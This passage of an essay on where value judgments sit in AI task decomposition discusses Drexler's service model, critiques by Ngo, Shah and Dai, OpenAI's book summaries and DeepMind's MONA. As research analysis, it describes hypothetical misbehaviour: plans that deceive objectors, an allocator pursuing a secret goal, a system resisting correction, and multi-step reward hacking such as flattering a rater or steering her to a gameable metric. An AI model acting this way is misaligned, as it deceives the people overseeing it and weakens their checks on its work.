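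This answers Dai's charge of equivocation fairly well, but it also shows that the value judgments have moved to the team that trains the assistant. The narrow learner can do without Helen's ranking of safety and independence because that team has already used one. If Helen is on the team, the ranking can be hers. Dai was unsure whether Christiano's imagined judge was the user deciding what she wants, an overseer guessing what the user wants, or a metaphor for a more abstract process. For Helen's father, the overseer might be an employee of an AI company who has never met him.

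In an earlier essay, which Dai quotes in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano describes the human operator evaluating proposals as if she were as clever as the AI agents helping her. Dai distinguished two things this could mean. Helen might come to understand why the flat is a good idea, or she might follow a procedure in which one assistant summarises the plan, another looks for flaws, and she gives it 8 out of 10 without quite understanding why it works. The second method can handle plans too complicated for anyone to understand, but the assistants then choose which considerations she sees. The experiments with grouped lists suggest that her score could depend on whether the summary has four lines about safety and one about company, or the reverse.

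Splitting up the question can also bring back the ambitious approach by accident. In another passage that Dai quotes, Christiano imagines a system that breaks its work into subquestions. The first is "What does the user want?", and the answer is a description of her values. The second is which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question seems harmless, but together they produce a machine that maximises its own estimate of what she cares about and may resist correction. In the exchange, Christiano called this much worse than simply trying to get the user what she wants, for instance by getting into a good position and asking her later.

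Dai's last objection was about speed and skill. A person playing chess against a superhuman machine may know that it is taking the better squares, but this won't help her unless she hands all her moves to a machine of her own that plays directly to win, ignoring her views about how to win. Christiano had argued that if she expects her rivals' resources to prove more useful, her assistant would do better by her own standards if it did what they do. He added that he might be skipping steps or missing something, and the exchange ended without agreement.

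The chess example supports Dai's point about competition, but it also shows why people would hesitate to do what his player does. She can let the machine choose every move because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Helen has no comparable definition to give a machine, so if she stops giving verdicts, the machine has to supply its own definition.

A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, makes a related case in reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The essay, which focuses on systems of intermediate ability, mainly argues that developers do not have to give AI systems long-term consequentialist motivations, meaning a drive to choose actions for the sake of distant outcomes. Leaving out these motivations may well make the systems safer, but what a system wants is separate from what it has to know. A hired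 carer may have no personal stake in how the next ten years go and still need to be told whether the club comes before the exercises.

### The cocoa and the cake

In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also work on alignment, argued that pursuing something as a means to another goal already involves some caution. They imagine a person whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and who doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. The baker has no cocoa powder, so takes on the smaller goal of getting some. If the oven melted during the shopping trip, or the eggs got broken in the rush to the shop, it would be much harder to bake the cake. Getting the cocoa therefore carries an unstated condition not to make the other steps much harder.

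Wentworth and Lorell then describe a restaurant where a chef baking one customer's cake doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order. The chef avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that any dish might need, and puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for nearly every dish, so a chef could protect them without seeing the menu. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that an AI system might have only goals of this kind, with no final goal, and would then tend to stay out of the way of people's plans, whatever they were.

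If this worked, a planner could hand out tasks without passing on the global tradeoffs. It would also help with the exercises, because an assistant that treated them as a means would stop when they left Helen's father too tired for the club, provided it knew they might interfere with it.

How much the assistant has to know depends on what it might damage. Almost nobody needs to be told why the oven should survive, but deciding who gets the eggs is harder. If there are six eggs, the cake needs three and another chef's omelettes need four, the instruction "don't make the other steps harder" doesn't determine who should go short. One commenter suggested solving this with internal prices. For example, a firm could charge a thousandth of a warehouse's upkeep for storing a couch that takes up 4 of its 4,000 square metres. A chef who knows the price of an egg can ignore the menu, just as the household's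 shoppers could ignore each other once they had a threshold for spending. But the right price depends on how much the restaurant wants cakes compared with omelettes, so whoever sets it needs to know that.

The condition also protects only those whose plans the assistant already counts. Another commenter remembered a camping trip when a friend played loud dance music in the woods at night. The friend saw no harm in it because nobody else was within hundreds of metres, but the commenter was thinking of the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees.

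Some good plans also involve deliberately breaking the condition. A restaurant that closes for a month to add tables stops every chef from working, and only someone who knows what the restaurant is for can judge whether the closure is worthwhile. Moving house at 79 would disrupt the appointments, the medicines and the visits all at once, so an assistant that avoided every such disruption would never suggest moving to the flat beside the club.

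## Drexler's plan for cancer research without a definition of human welfare

Christiano proposes a single assistant that has little information about what its user ultimately wants but handles everything she brings to it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, instead describes a future in which many separate AI systems each do one kind of job. He argues that they could take over cancer research without anyone first defining human welfare for them.

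Drexler calls this arrangement *Comprehensive AI Services*, or CAIS. A *service* is an AI system that delivers a bounded result, such as a translated document, with bounded resources in a bounded time. The services are "comprehensive" because developing a new service is itself a service, so when no existing system can do a job, other systems build one that can. Together they could do whatever a general intelligence could, but no single system would have to pursue a goal of its own for years.

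### Who does what in cancer research

In section 28 of the report, Drexler discusses an example from Nate Soares's paper "The Value Learning Problem". Soares imagines someone telling a superintelligent machine to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on. Even if kidnapping were forbidden, the machine could still do something else that nobody had thought to forbid. It therefore seems that someone would have to give the machine a full account of what people value before it started work.

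Drexler replies that developers would be unlikely to hand over cancer research as one task. He lists the roles and tasks that biomedical research and its applications already involve:

| Area | Roles and tasks |
|---|---|
| Scientific research | Developing techniques, carrying out experiments, modelling biological systems |
| Research direction | Allocating resources, managing projects, competitors, reviewers |
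| Clinical practice | Patients, physicians, health service providers |
| Oversight | Citizens' groups, regulatory agencies, legislatures |

AI systems could take over the technical and managerial work piece by piece. A system that predicts how a drug binds to a protein requires knowledge of chemistry, and it cannot output a plan to kidnap anyone. The task doesn't need a formal definition either. Drexler points out that nobody has fully defined a good translation, yet translation systems learn to produce good translations, and he expects many biomedical tasks to be similar.

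Drexler acknowledges that allocating resources is different. He writes that people who manage projects and divide money have to compare proposals on both their technical merits and their "costs and benefits to human beings". He says that investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use call for strong human oversight, and that this oversight is part of the task.

Drexler's section title, "Automating biomedical R&D does not require defining human welfare", is therefore true but is a weaker claim than it may seem. Medical charities fund cancer research every year without defining human welfare, but their trustees still judge what is worth having whenever they divide the money. Drexler's plan keeps that judgment. He concludes that his approach leaves the problems of value alignment "bounded and mitigated", not that it removes them.

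### A menu with three portfolios

Drexler leaves the large choices to people. Machines have an advantage in tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, because they are fast. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and their criteria may be unclear, but people usually have time to think about them. American officials, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, although it provides for a very fast counterattack. Drexler argues that a system good enough to make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest excellent options, so people lose little by keeping the choice.

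A system that only suggests options does not need to know how much of one benefit is worth giving up for another. Drexler recommends that it use *Pareto criteria*. The system drops an option if some other option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It then suggests the remaining options.

Suppose a cancer charity has £300 million to spend and an AI system proposes three research portfolios. The figures are invented.

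| Portfolio | Years of life gained | Years of severe pain prevented | Trial volunteers seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection of common adult cancers | 40,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Pain relief and end-of-life care | 10,000 | 60,000 | 20 |
| Drugs for childhood cancers | 15,000 | 5,000 | 30 |

Early detection does better than the childhood drugs in all three columns, so the system drops the childhood drugs. It doesn't need to be told whether the trustees care more about long life or about pain, because trustees with either priority would choose early detection on these measures. If the columns cover everything that matters, this step removes a value judgment.

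Early detection and pain relief both remain as options. Early detection gives 30,000 more years of life than pain relief, which prevents 50,000 more years of severe pain. The trustees should choose early detection if they think a year of life is worth more than preventing about 1.7 years of severe pain, and pain relief if they think it is worth less. They don't need an exact rate, only whether it is above or below 1.7. This question is hard, but it is much narrower than "What is human welfare?", and Drexler deserves credit for narrowing it.

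The same portfolios and forecasts can produce a menu of one, two or three items, depending on which columns the planner includes in the table. If the planner leaves out the pain column, early detection beats pain relief on years of life and ties on harm to volunteers. The menu then has one item, and the trustees seem to have nothing to decide. The American welfare department had the same problem with its arthritis programs. Alternatively, the planner could keep the pain column and add one for children's deaths prevented. The childhood drugs' 15,000 years of life could come entirely from saving 250 children who would each live another 60 years. Neither of the other portfolios saves any children, so the drugs would return to the menu.

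Including every measure that anyone cares about would not solve this, because screening removes fewer options as measures are added. If a thousand portfolios were scored at random on two unrelated measures, the system would keep seven or eight of them on average. With three measures it would keep about 29, and with ten about three-quarters of the thousand. Real measures often rise and fall together, so screening would usually remove more options than this. But a planner with a long list of measures may still have far more surviving options than the trustees can read, and someone would have to narrow them down by another rule.

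The charity could also split its money between early detection and pain relief. If half a portfolio gives half the results, an even split would give 25,000 years of life, prevent 35,000 years of pain and harm 20 volunteers. This and every other mixture of the two pass the screening, so somebody must decide which mixtures to show. Judging by the experiments on grouped lists, showing four versions of early detection and one of pain relief may well attract more money to early detection.

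### What models of approval can add

Drexler partly answers the question of who chooses the columns. In section 26, on AI systems that design things, he proposes using machine learning to predict what people would approve or disapprove of. Such models could ensure that a design system considers common concerns, includes the usual useful features and drops options with very bad side effects. The system would also ask users what they want and explain the options. A model trained on thousands of patients' accounts would probably suggest a column for pain.

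The same models could deal with the kidnappings Soares describes, since almost everyone disapproves of kidnapping. Drexler later remarked that most AI nightmares involve felonies, so a system could also consult the law. But predictions of approval are most useful where people agree. The trustees can learn something about public opinion from a prediction that 55 percent of the public would choose early detection, but if the system then removes pain relief from the options, it has made their choice for them.

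Drexler also wants competing systems to propose plans and criticise each other's. Enthoven and Rowen liked competition among the armed services for much the same reason, since a rival has an incentive to point out what a central planner missed. Whether competition helps depends on what the competitors gain by winning. Drexler warns that if developers succeed by creating demand for their systems' advice, the most appealing advice will often be harmful. He compares it to food that stimulates the appetite regardless of health. An AI adviser could make its menus popular with trustees by leaving out the columns they would find unpleasant to discuss.

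If trustees publish their menu and its columns, patients and doctors at least have something definite to dispute, as senators did when McNamara published his threshold. The parent of a child with leukaemia could ask why no column counts children. That parent would find it harder to challenge Soares's machine, because the choice of whether to count children might be somewhere in its internal calculations.

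### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the ideas with Drexler several times, accepted in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that AI services would probably replace people in many difficult jobs before anyone built a single system that could do everything. But he doubted that this arrangement would last. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

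Ngo was doubtful partly because he thought many tasks do not split cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from essays, conversations and a lot of background knowledge, and which kept changing as he wrote. He did not see how one service could hold this understanding while another wrote the comments. He allowed that a powerful AI system might have parts, as a brain has lobes. But he doubted that the best parts would do jobs that people could specify or even understand, because systems trained as a whole were already beating systems with hand-designed components.

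Drexler answered a similar objection in correspondence with Rohin Shah, who had summarized the report. He thought a unified agent looks simpler only because its mechanism is hidden. Whatever connects the skills inside such an agent could presumably connect separate services too. He also expected few direct links between skills as different as organic synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning. Shah suspected that the links look sparse because human minds are limited. He expected that, with enough data and computing power, an integrated system would eventually do better than a collection of services at any task, although collections might stay ahead for a time on the most complex ones.

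Even if Drexler is right that the skills can be separated, the value judgments are harder to separate. A chemist working on early detection and a nurse studying pain relief may not need to know anything about each other's work, but both want part of the same £300 million. Someone still has to weigh early detection against pain relief, as the household's planner weighed food against travel.

Ngo also expected organisations to cut people out of decisions to become more efficient. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it, a company has no reason to keep the executive. It may then merge its narrow systems into one that both makes and carries out decisions, and give it an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. In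 the report, however, Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, because the risks of giving it up would grow as the benefits shrank.

Shah mostly sided with Drexler. He expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped solve problems like cancer and climate change. He compared this to his own use of Google Maps, which he nearly always follows after checking that it is not sending him down a closed road. Ngo replied that someone in this position is only ready to press a stop button. In his view, the AI would be doing the chief executive's job, and the people would be like a board of directors. Shah thought people have considerable control over today's chief executives, at least compared with what they would have over a superintelligent agent pursuing a long-term goal.

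The comparison with a map works partly because the driver has already chosen the destination. Whether a road is closed is a question of fact. Trustees who approve a portfolio because its forecasts look sound are also checking facts, and they could do this well for years without asking whether they prefer longer life or less pain. A person can stay in the loop in this sense while the value judgment is made by whoever wrote the system's instructions, or by nobody.

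### The system that allocates the others

Ngo's objection about allocation applies most directly to the planner. Somebody has to combine the services to do new tasks, and if an AI system does this, it will need a broad understanding of the world. Ngo calls this system an overseer, but it does the planner's job. Many services can be trained to pursue only their assigned tasks. Ngo thought this was much less clear for a system that allocates other services on a large scale, because it may have to carry out and monitor plans over arbitrarily long periods. If it develops its own goals, it can use all the other services to pursue them.

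One could try to bound this system by giving it a year and a budget. Suppose the charity's allocator must spend £30 million by December and will be judged on the results up to then. It will fund trials that finish in November and neglect a vaccine that needs another twelve years. To prevent this, someone has to score the half-finished vaccine, much as Dietterich's programmer had to score the doors, and the score depends on how much the charity values longer lives compared with less pain. If people supply the scores, the allocator can stay within its year, but those people will have made a large part of the global tradeoff themselves. If they don't, the allocator has to plan for the whole twelve years, and it must either be told what the research is for or work that out.

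Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the allocator itself out of bounded services. Shah agreed that he would make this argument, and that the disagreement was about how well tasks can be split. He pointed out that broad knowledge does not by itself make a system dangerous, since a good translator needs to know a lot about the world. He added that if services did develop long-term goals, people could still monitor which services were used for which tasks and limit the information each received. This would help catch an allocator with a secret goal, but it would not show whether an allocator without one had the right scores.

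### A plan maker and a plan executor

Shah had suggested dividing any long task between two services. A *plan maker* thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and a *plan executor* carries out the plan's next step. Each is bounded, and together they could do almost anything. Shah thought the combination would still not seek power or resources as a means to some long-term goal.

Wei Dai asked why the hour's limit would stop a plan maker, if told to plan a cure for cancer, from producing a plan that caused human extinction and deceived anyone who might object. Shah conceded that he had put his point wrongly, and that the plan could include deception even if the plan maker did not aim to deceive. He still thought this problem was easier to deal with, because people could read the plan before it was carried out and check it with a model of human approval. Dai was imagining a developer in a hurry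 who had removed that stage, so that the plan maker wrote its plans only for machines. Dai saw no great difficulty in connecting a plan maker to a plan executor and then to the internet, where it could find any other services it needed.

Dai's question exposes an ambiguity in the word "bounded". "Write a plan for curing cancer within an hour" is a bounded task, and the plan maker completes it by handing over a plan. But the time limit restricts only the work that goes into the plan and not what the plan may do, so the goal of curing cancer is as open-ended as before, and everything Soares worried about can reappear in the plan.

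One participant in the discussion at first thought that Drexler would never give software a goal as broad as curing cancer, and that people would have to break it into narrower tasks first. After rereading the report, he decided that Drexler probably imagined senior officials using a powerful planning service and restricting access to it. People still have to make the planning decisions under either reading, but under the second they might do so by choosing from plans that a machine wrote.

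Soares later put a related objection to Drexler. He argued that if people divide intelligence into separate services, they may leave out what makes it powerful, and the services won't matter much. Otherwise, one service will have enough general ability to bring back the whole alignment problem. The plan maker is the obvious candidate. Soares seems right about how much ability is required, but his argument doesn't show that Drexler's structure is useless. A very able plan maker is safer if people can read, compare and reject its plans than if it acts on them directly, provided that people can tell a good plan from a bad one.

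### How the forecast has fared

Drexler published the report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many uses. A single language model can translate, write software, answer medical questions and draft a research plan, but readers of the report could easily have expected developers to train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

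In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He also thought that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had supposed, and that developers would probably build them. But he argued that his account of how to organise the work still held. He now called it an *open agency*. To build a factory or develop a drug, for example, some systems would propose plans, others would criticise them, and others would carry out the chosen plan on a schedule and a budget. Drexler stressed that the division is between roles, and that one large, very capable model could in principle fill any or all of them.

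That clarification makes the plan easier to carry out, but it weakens one of its protections. If copies of the same model propose the portfolios, criticise them and predict what the public will dislike, they may all overlook the same column. Drexler asks for diverse systems partly for this reason. The clarification also means that the systems doing the work now contain information about human values. A chemistry program could not weigh pain against death, but a language model doing the same job has been trained on a great deal of writing about that choice.

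In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025), Drexler wrote that he had not foreseen how strong and general language models would become, but that the broader picture remained intact. His example was Biomni, a system from a Stanford group in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. It resembles the scientific part of his 2019 list, with a general model in charge. Drexler now describes generality as the specialised role of coordinating everything else. He also warns that a model specialised in this role could direct enormous AI resources while having few capabilities itself, which is close to Ngo's worry about the allocator.

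By January 2026 Drexler thought events had largely matched his expectations. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he notes that systems with many components have become dominant, and that the workflows people call "agentic" mostly organise work around tasks. In his scheme, people still choose among the plans, while AI advisers point out problems and clarify the tradeoffs.

Drexler seems to have been right about the components, as the teams of agents now working under a lead agent also illustrate. The evidence on human choice is more mixed. Many of the general-purpose agents that companies offered in 2025 and 2026 use one model to plan a job, carry it out and check the result, and the user often never sees a list of alternatives. This does not refute him, because he was writing about strategic decisions rather than routine tasks, but dividing a charity's research money can look routine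 to a busy trustee. An agent asked to "draft this year's grants" can produce a sensible budget in minutes, with a ranking of life and pain built into it, and the trustee may sign it without learning that there was a choice to make.

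## OpenAI's book summaries

Summarising a novel, like Drexler's example of translation, is a task that nobody has fully defined, but it involves more choice. A translator has to deal with every sentence, while someone who cuts 100,000 words to a few hundred leaves out nearly everything. The instruction "Summarise this book" does not specify what to keep, so it is a small open-ended goal.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at OpenAI that Christiano helped to manage split the goal of summarizing a book into hundreds of bounded tasks and trained a language model on people's judgments of each one. The team wanted a way to oversee work that people don't have time to check in full. Their experiment also tests how well local preferences work for producing a good summary of a whole book, because some people judged the pieces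 without reading the book, and others read the book and judged the final summary.

### Two hundred passages, one summary

The researchers used *recursive task decomposition*, splitting a task into smaller ones and splitting those again until each was small enough to do directly. *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, lists independence of the subtasks as one property of a good split. Someone summarising a paragraph, for example, should not need to understand the whole book.

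The planner was a program that followed a fixed rule. It split each book into passages of roughly 600 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 450 words, at blank lines or chapter breaks where possible. An average book gave about 200 passages. The model, a version of GPT-3, summarised each one in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries at a time for the model to summarise again, and usually repeated this for two more rounds until one summary was left.

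To train the model, people first wrote example summaries for it to imitate, then compared pairs of its own summaries and chose the better one. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. The researchers told raters to penalise a summary that included small details or left out something more important, but raters judged it only against the text the model had been given. If that text was itself a set of summaries, raters did not penalise the new summary for repeating mistakes about the book that were already in them.

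No reward passed from one task to another. If the model left a clue out of its summary of a passage and this spoiled the final summary, its reward for the passage summary stayed the same. Dietterich's robot likewise learned to leave the first room without regard to what came next.

This saved a lot of work. A person took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single task. Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to consult the original text when judging the later rounds, but started with a simpler version that left this out, because the model could read only 2,048 tokens at once and checking the original would have made the raters' job harder.

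### Lower scores for the whole than for any part

To test the model on books it could not have seen, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and then they rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 percent scored 5. The human summaries sometimes scored no higher than that, but they were much better on average.

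The whole-book summaries scored clearly lower than the model's work on any individual task. Accumulated errors could explain this even if every rater judged importance perfectly. If each of four rounds kept nine-tenths of what mattered, only about two-thirds would remain at the end. So the lower scores alone do not show that local judgments were the problem.

The effect of the chunk boundaries is harder to explain away. To get several different summaries from a model set to give the same output every time, the researchers moved the boundaries at random, and the summaries changed noticeably. Where the program cut a book affected what readers learned about it, much as the brackets on the Wesleyan form affected who got financial aid, though few people would call the choice of where to cut a value judgment. The program also gave every passage the same limit of 128 tokens, regardless of how important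 its contents were. Later rounds could drop minor details, but they could not restore important ones that had been left out.

*In an Instant*, one of the 40 books, is about Finn, a girl who dies in a crash and watches her family and friends as a ghost. In a summary that scored 2, her friend Mo dies in the crash and later turns up at a wedding. The summary omits Finn and the family friend whose trick led to her brother's death. A reader who checked the summary of one passage might have noticed nothing wrong, since a single passage may not make clear who is dead.

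Some of the results favour decomposition. A model trained only to summarise the first dozen or so passages of books and merge those summaries did about as well on whole books as one trained on tasks from every round. Only six of the 40 books were non-fiction, but their summaries included four of the five with the highest average ratings. Perhaps historians more often explain within a chapter why its contents matter than novelists do, which would make it safer to judge importance from the chapter alone.

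### A hand, a clue and a cooling marriage

Wu and colleagues give three examples of what can go wrong when the model sees one passage at a time. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. In a mystery, a detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of what the detective reveals in chapter 30. And in a novel, love or resentment may grow gradually through signs that are each too minor to include in a chapter's summary.

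The third problem can arise even if every task is done well. Suppose a wife in a novel leaves her husband because he slights her in 60 of the book's 200 passages. Each summary has room for five points, and the slight is always the eighth most important thing in its passage, so the model leaves it out all 60 times. A rater who compares each summary with its passage approves every one. The slights never reach the next round of summarizing, so the final summary cannot explain why she leaves him.

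Helen could miss a change in her father in the same way. One week he skips a card game, and another week he leaves half his lunch. The carer rightly thinks neither is worth reporting. After fifty-two accurate weekly notes, Helen could conclude that nothing had changed, even though her father had stopped seeing his friends that year.

In each of these cases, the missing piece may be information or judgment about what matters. One way to tell is to give people the missing facts and see whether they still disagree. Anyone who reads the whole chapter knows that the man wants a dance, so the mistake about the hand comes from missing information. So does the lost clue, though that information comes later in the book. The slights involve both, because a rater who knew that the marriage would end might keep some of them but would still have to decide how much of the summary the marriage deserves.

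A summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* gives a clearer example of missing judgment. Raters complained that it never mentioned his presidency. The model very probably knew that Obama had been president, because it often drew on what it had learned before this training. For example, it still wrote "Voldemort" when the researchers changed the characters' names in a Harry Potter book. But it did not treat Obama's presidency as important enough to include, which readers would call an error.

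Two readers can also prefer different summaries without either being wrong. The best human summary of the memoir opens with Obama's youth and family, while the best model-written one opens with his election and then covers health care and an oil spill. Someone curious about Obama himself would prefer the first, and someone curious about his government would prefer the second. Rereading the book would not settle which summary is better, so the choice is a value judgment.

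### Reading the whole book at once

The model arguably needed more context than it had. The program gave it as many earlier summaries as would fit, but those contained only what earlier tasks had kept, and nothing from later in the book. Giving the merging steps access to the original text works better. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) tried several ways of doing this on legal and narrative texts, and all of them improved on merging summaries alone.

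By early 2026 many models could read an entire novel at once, which avoids splitting it at all. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, used this to study what models think important. They asked nine models, each able to read more than 500,000 tokens, to summarise 150 novels, once with the full text and once with only the title and author. They then matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it described, and did the same for Wikipedia's plot summaries. These are the averages:

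| | Wikipedia | Models with full text | Models with title only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters the summary leaves out | 22% | 27% | 42% |
| Sentences that match no chapter | 9% | 5% | 23% |
| Average position in the book (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Having the full text led the models to skip fewer chapters and write far fewer sentences that matched nothing in the book. But it also made their emphasis less like that of Wikipedia's editors, because the models, especially the larger ones, concentrated more on the endings. In 2021, raters had complained that the model dwelt on earlier material.

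The average shift towards the end is small, and Wikipedia's editors are only one group of readers, who might be wrong about which parts of a novel are most interesting. A model may also fail to use text it has been given. Hicke and colleagues checked which chapter one of the smaller models attended to most as it wrote each sentence. The sentence described that chapter about nine times in ten for a novel of 17 chapters, but less than a third of the time for one of 51 chapters. Some of what looks like poor judgment may therefore still be due to missing information, even when the model has the full text.

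Other experiments suggest that judgment is a separate problem. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models writing stories often set something up early and never return to it, even when the earlier text is in their context. The researchers extracted set-ups and their payoffs from existing books and trained models on these explicitly. This could teach a model that a clue needs a solution, but it would not help the model decide how much a marriage matters compared with a murder.

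Models also seem to rank information in similar ways, and their users can't easily inspect that ranking. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise scientific texts and meetings in 10 to 200 words, on the assumption that shorter summaries drop the least important points first. The models largely kept the same points, but their choices matched human experts' judgments only weakly. When the researchers asked the models directly what was important, the answers did not match what the models had kept. Users may therefore learn more about a model's ranking by comparing its summaries than by asking it.

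### Letting the model choose the pieces

Wu and colleagues hoped that a model might learn how to split a book instead of following a fixed rule, though they doubted this would preserve themes spread thinly across many chapters. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show how a better planner can help with a simpler task, finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one half of the list contains 1, 7 and 9 and the other contains 2, 5 and 8. If each worker reports the second-smallest number in its half, they report 7 and 5, and the correct answer, 2, is lost. The planner instead told each worker to report its two smallest numbers, so their reports always include the correct answer.

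With this system, splitting texts of 128,000 tokens gave better results than a single reading on several tasks, including summarisation, because the 2024 models tested made more mistakes as texts got longer. Splitting failed when the task was to identify a character whose name the researchers had removed from a script, because the evidence was scattered through the dialogue.

The planner could rewrite the instruction about numbers because "second smallest" has an exact meaning. To preserve the 60 slights, it would have to suspect resentment before it could tell each worker to look for signs of it. The planner could read the whole book to find out, but then the workers would be relying on a judgment the planner had already made.

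As a simple way to convey the overall purpose, Wu and colleagues reran the whole procedure with a question about the book attached to every task. They asked the model to answer the question or report anything relevant. They judged that the resulting summaries correctly answered 29 of 100 sampled questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Each question required a new run through the book. This shows that the model does better when each task includes its purpose, but somebody still had to choose the question.

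More recent models can choose the pieces themselves. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model search a long text with computer code, extract the parts it selects and call copies of itself to read them. With GPT-5, this scored a median of 26 percent higher than repeatedly condensing the text to fit the model's context window. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the main experiments with two other models, found that recursion could also make them overthink and issue redundant calls. The gains came on benchmark tasks, which specify what to look for. A request to summarise a novel leaves the model to decide that, so a model that learns to split the novel takes over the planner's value judgments along with the work of planning.

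### Do good parts make a good whole?

In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose decomposing tasks that are too hard for people to judge. A highly capable planner would split the task into pieces and later combine the results. An AI system of roughly human ability, which people keep up to date with their values, would do and judge each piece. Nobody would give feedback on whether the complete solution reflected people's values, so the proposal depends on what they call *part-to-complete generalization*, the hypothesis that if the solutions to the parts are aligned with human values, the whole will be too.

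They expect this to hold to some extent, because a planner trained on judgments of the parts may pick up the intention behind them. But they also give a counterexample, in which an assistant has to book one dinner for a group. Its three subtasks are to ask a guest which restaurants they like, find one that suits everyone, and book a table. The assistant could do each subtask perfectly and still book every restaurant the guests mention before looking for one that suits them all.

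Anyone who saw the complete plan would object to the 18 reservations. The right choice for the assistant is less clear if no restaurant suits everyone. Someone has to decide whose wishes to set aside, and a judge who sees one guest's answers at a time has no part in that decision.

In Mai and colleagues' outline, the planner's reward is a score for the correctness of the complete solution plus the sum of the scores for the parts. Taken literally, this counts every part equally, so splitting "safety" into more tasks would give it more weight, as it did with Helen's objectives. The correctness score comes from a program that applies fixed rules. Such a program can check whether a restaurant has been booked, but not whether someone is having a good old age.

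They suggest three ways to make the hypothesis more likely to hold. Developers could restrict how the planner combines the parts, which would rule out the 18 reservations. They could also avoid making the parts too small, since simpler parts leave more of the difficulty to the step that combines them. This is a problem for the hope that small enough tasks need only local preferences. Finally, the human-level system could judge a summary of the complete solution. That would catch many errors, but whoever writes the summary has to know which features of the solution matter, which was also the difficulty in summarizing the books.

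Mai and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis with a method called *sandwiching*, in which people without expertise judge the parts of a task and experts then judge the whole. The book experiment was a rough version of this. The whole came out worse than the parts, but the experiment can't show how much of that was due to poor local judgments rather than to the small context window and the build-up of errors. A cleaner test would have two groups judge the same passage summaries, one that had read the book and one that hadn't, and train a model on each group's choices. If readers preferred the final summaries from the model trained on the first group's choices, the difference would measure what local judgment had missed.

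Later work is less directly relevant to the hypothesis. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) found that models that refuse harmful requests when working alone can contribute to harm when one delegates work to another. This is evidence against assuming that a system will behave well because its parts do, but it concerns plainly harmful requests rather than tradeoffs between things people want.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, make a more general argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider AI agents that produce many studies of whether a new model is safe. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-five chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million if they are independent, but could be as high as one in five if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. A reviewer who correctly judged each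 study's uncertainty could still be badly wrong about their combined uncertainty, because no single study shows how it is connected to the others.

Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful when each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true. For the book summaries, it depended on what the rater was judging. A rater could check whether a passage's summary was accurate in a few minutes, but might need to read the rest of the book, another 12 hours, to know whether the passage mattered.

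## Training on single steps with a far-sighted overseer

In OpenAI's book experiment, each passage summary earned its own reward, regardless of what came later in the book. In January 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a training method that also keeps the rewards separate, called Myopic (short-sighted) Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. The agent learns from one step at a time, but the overseer scores each step partly by how useful it is likely to be later.

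Farquhar, Varma and colleagues designed the method in *MONA* (2025) to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. Some hacks take a single step, such as flattering Helen when she marks the assistant's work. A *multi-step* hack needs at least two steps that earn the high reward only in combination. For example, an assistant might persuade Helen in March to judge it by emergency admissions, then keep her father in his armchair for the rest of the year. Multi-step hacks can be harder to detect, because an early step can weaken the checks on later ones.

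### Two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with everything that follows from it. At time t, it looks for the action that maximises

E[ r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T) ]

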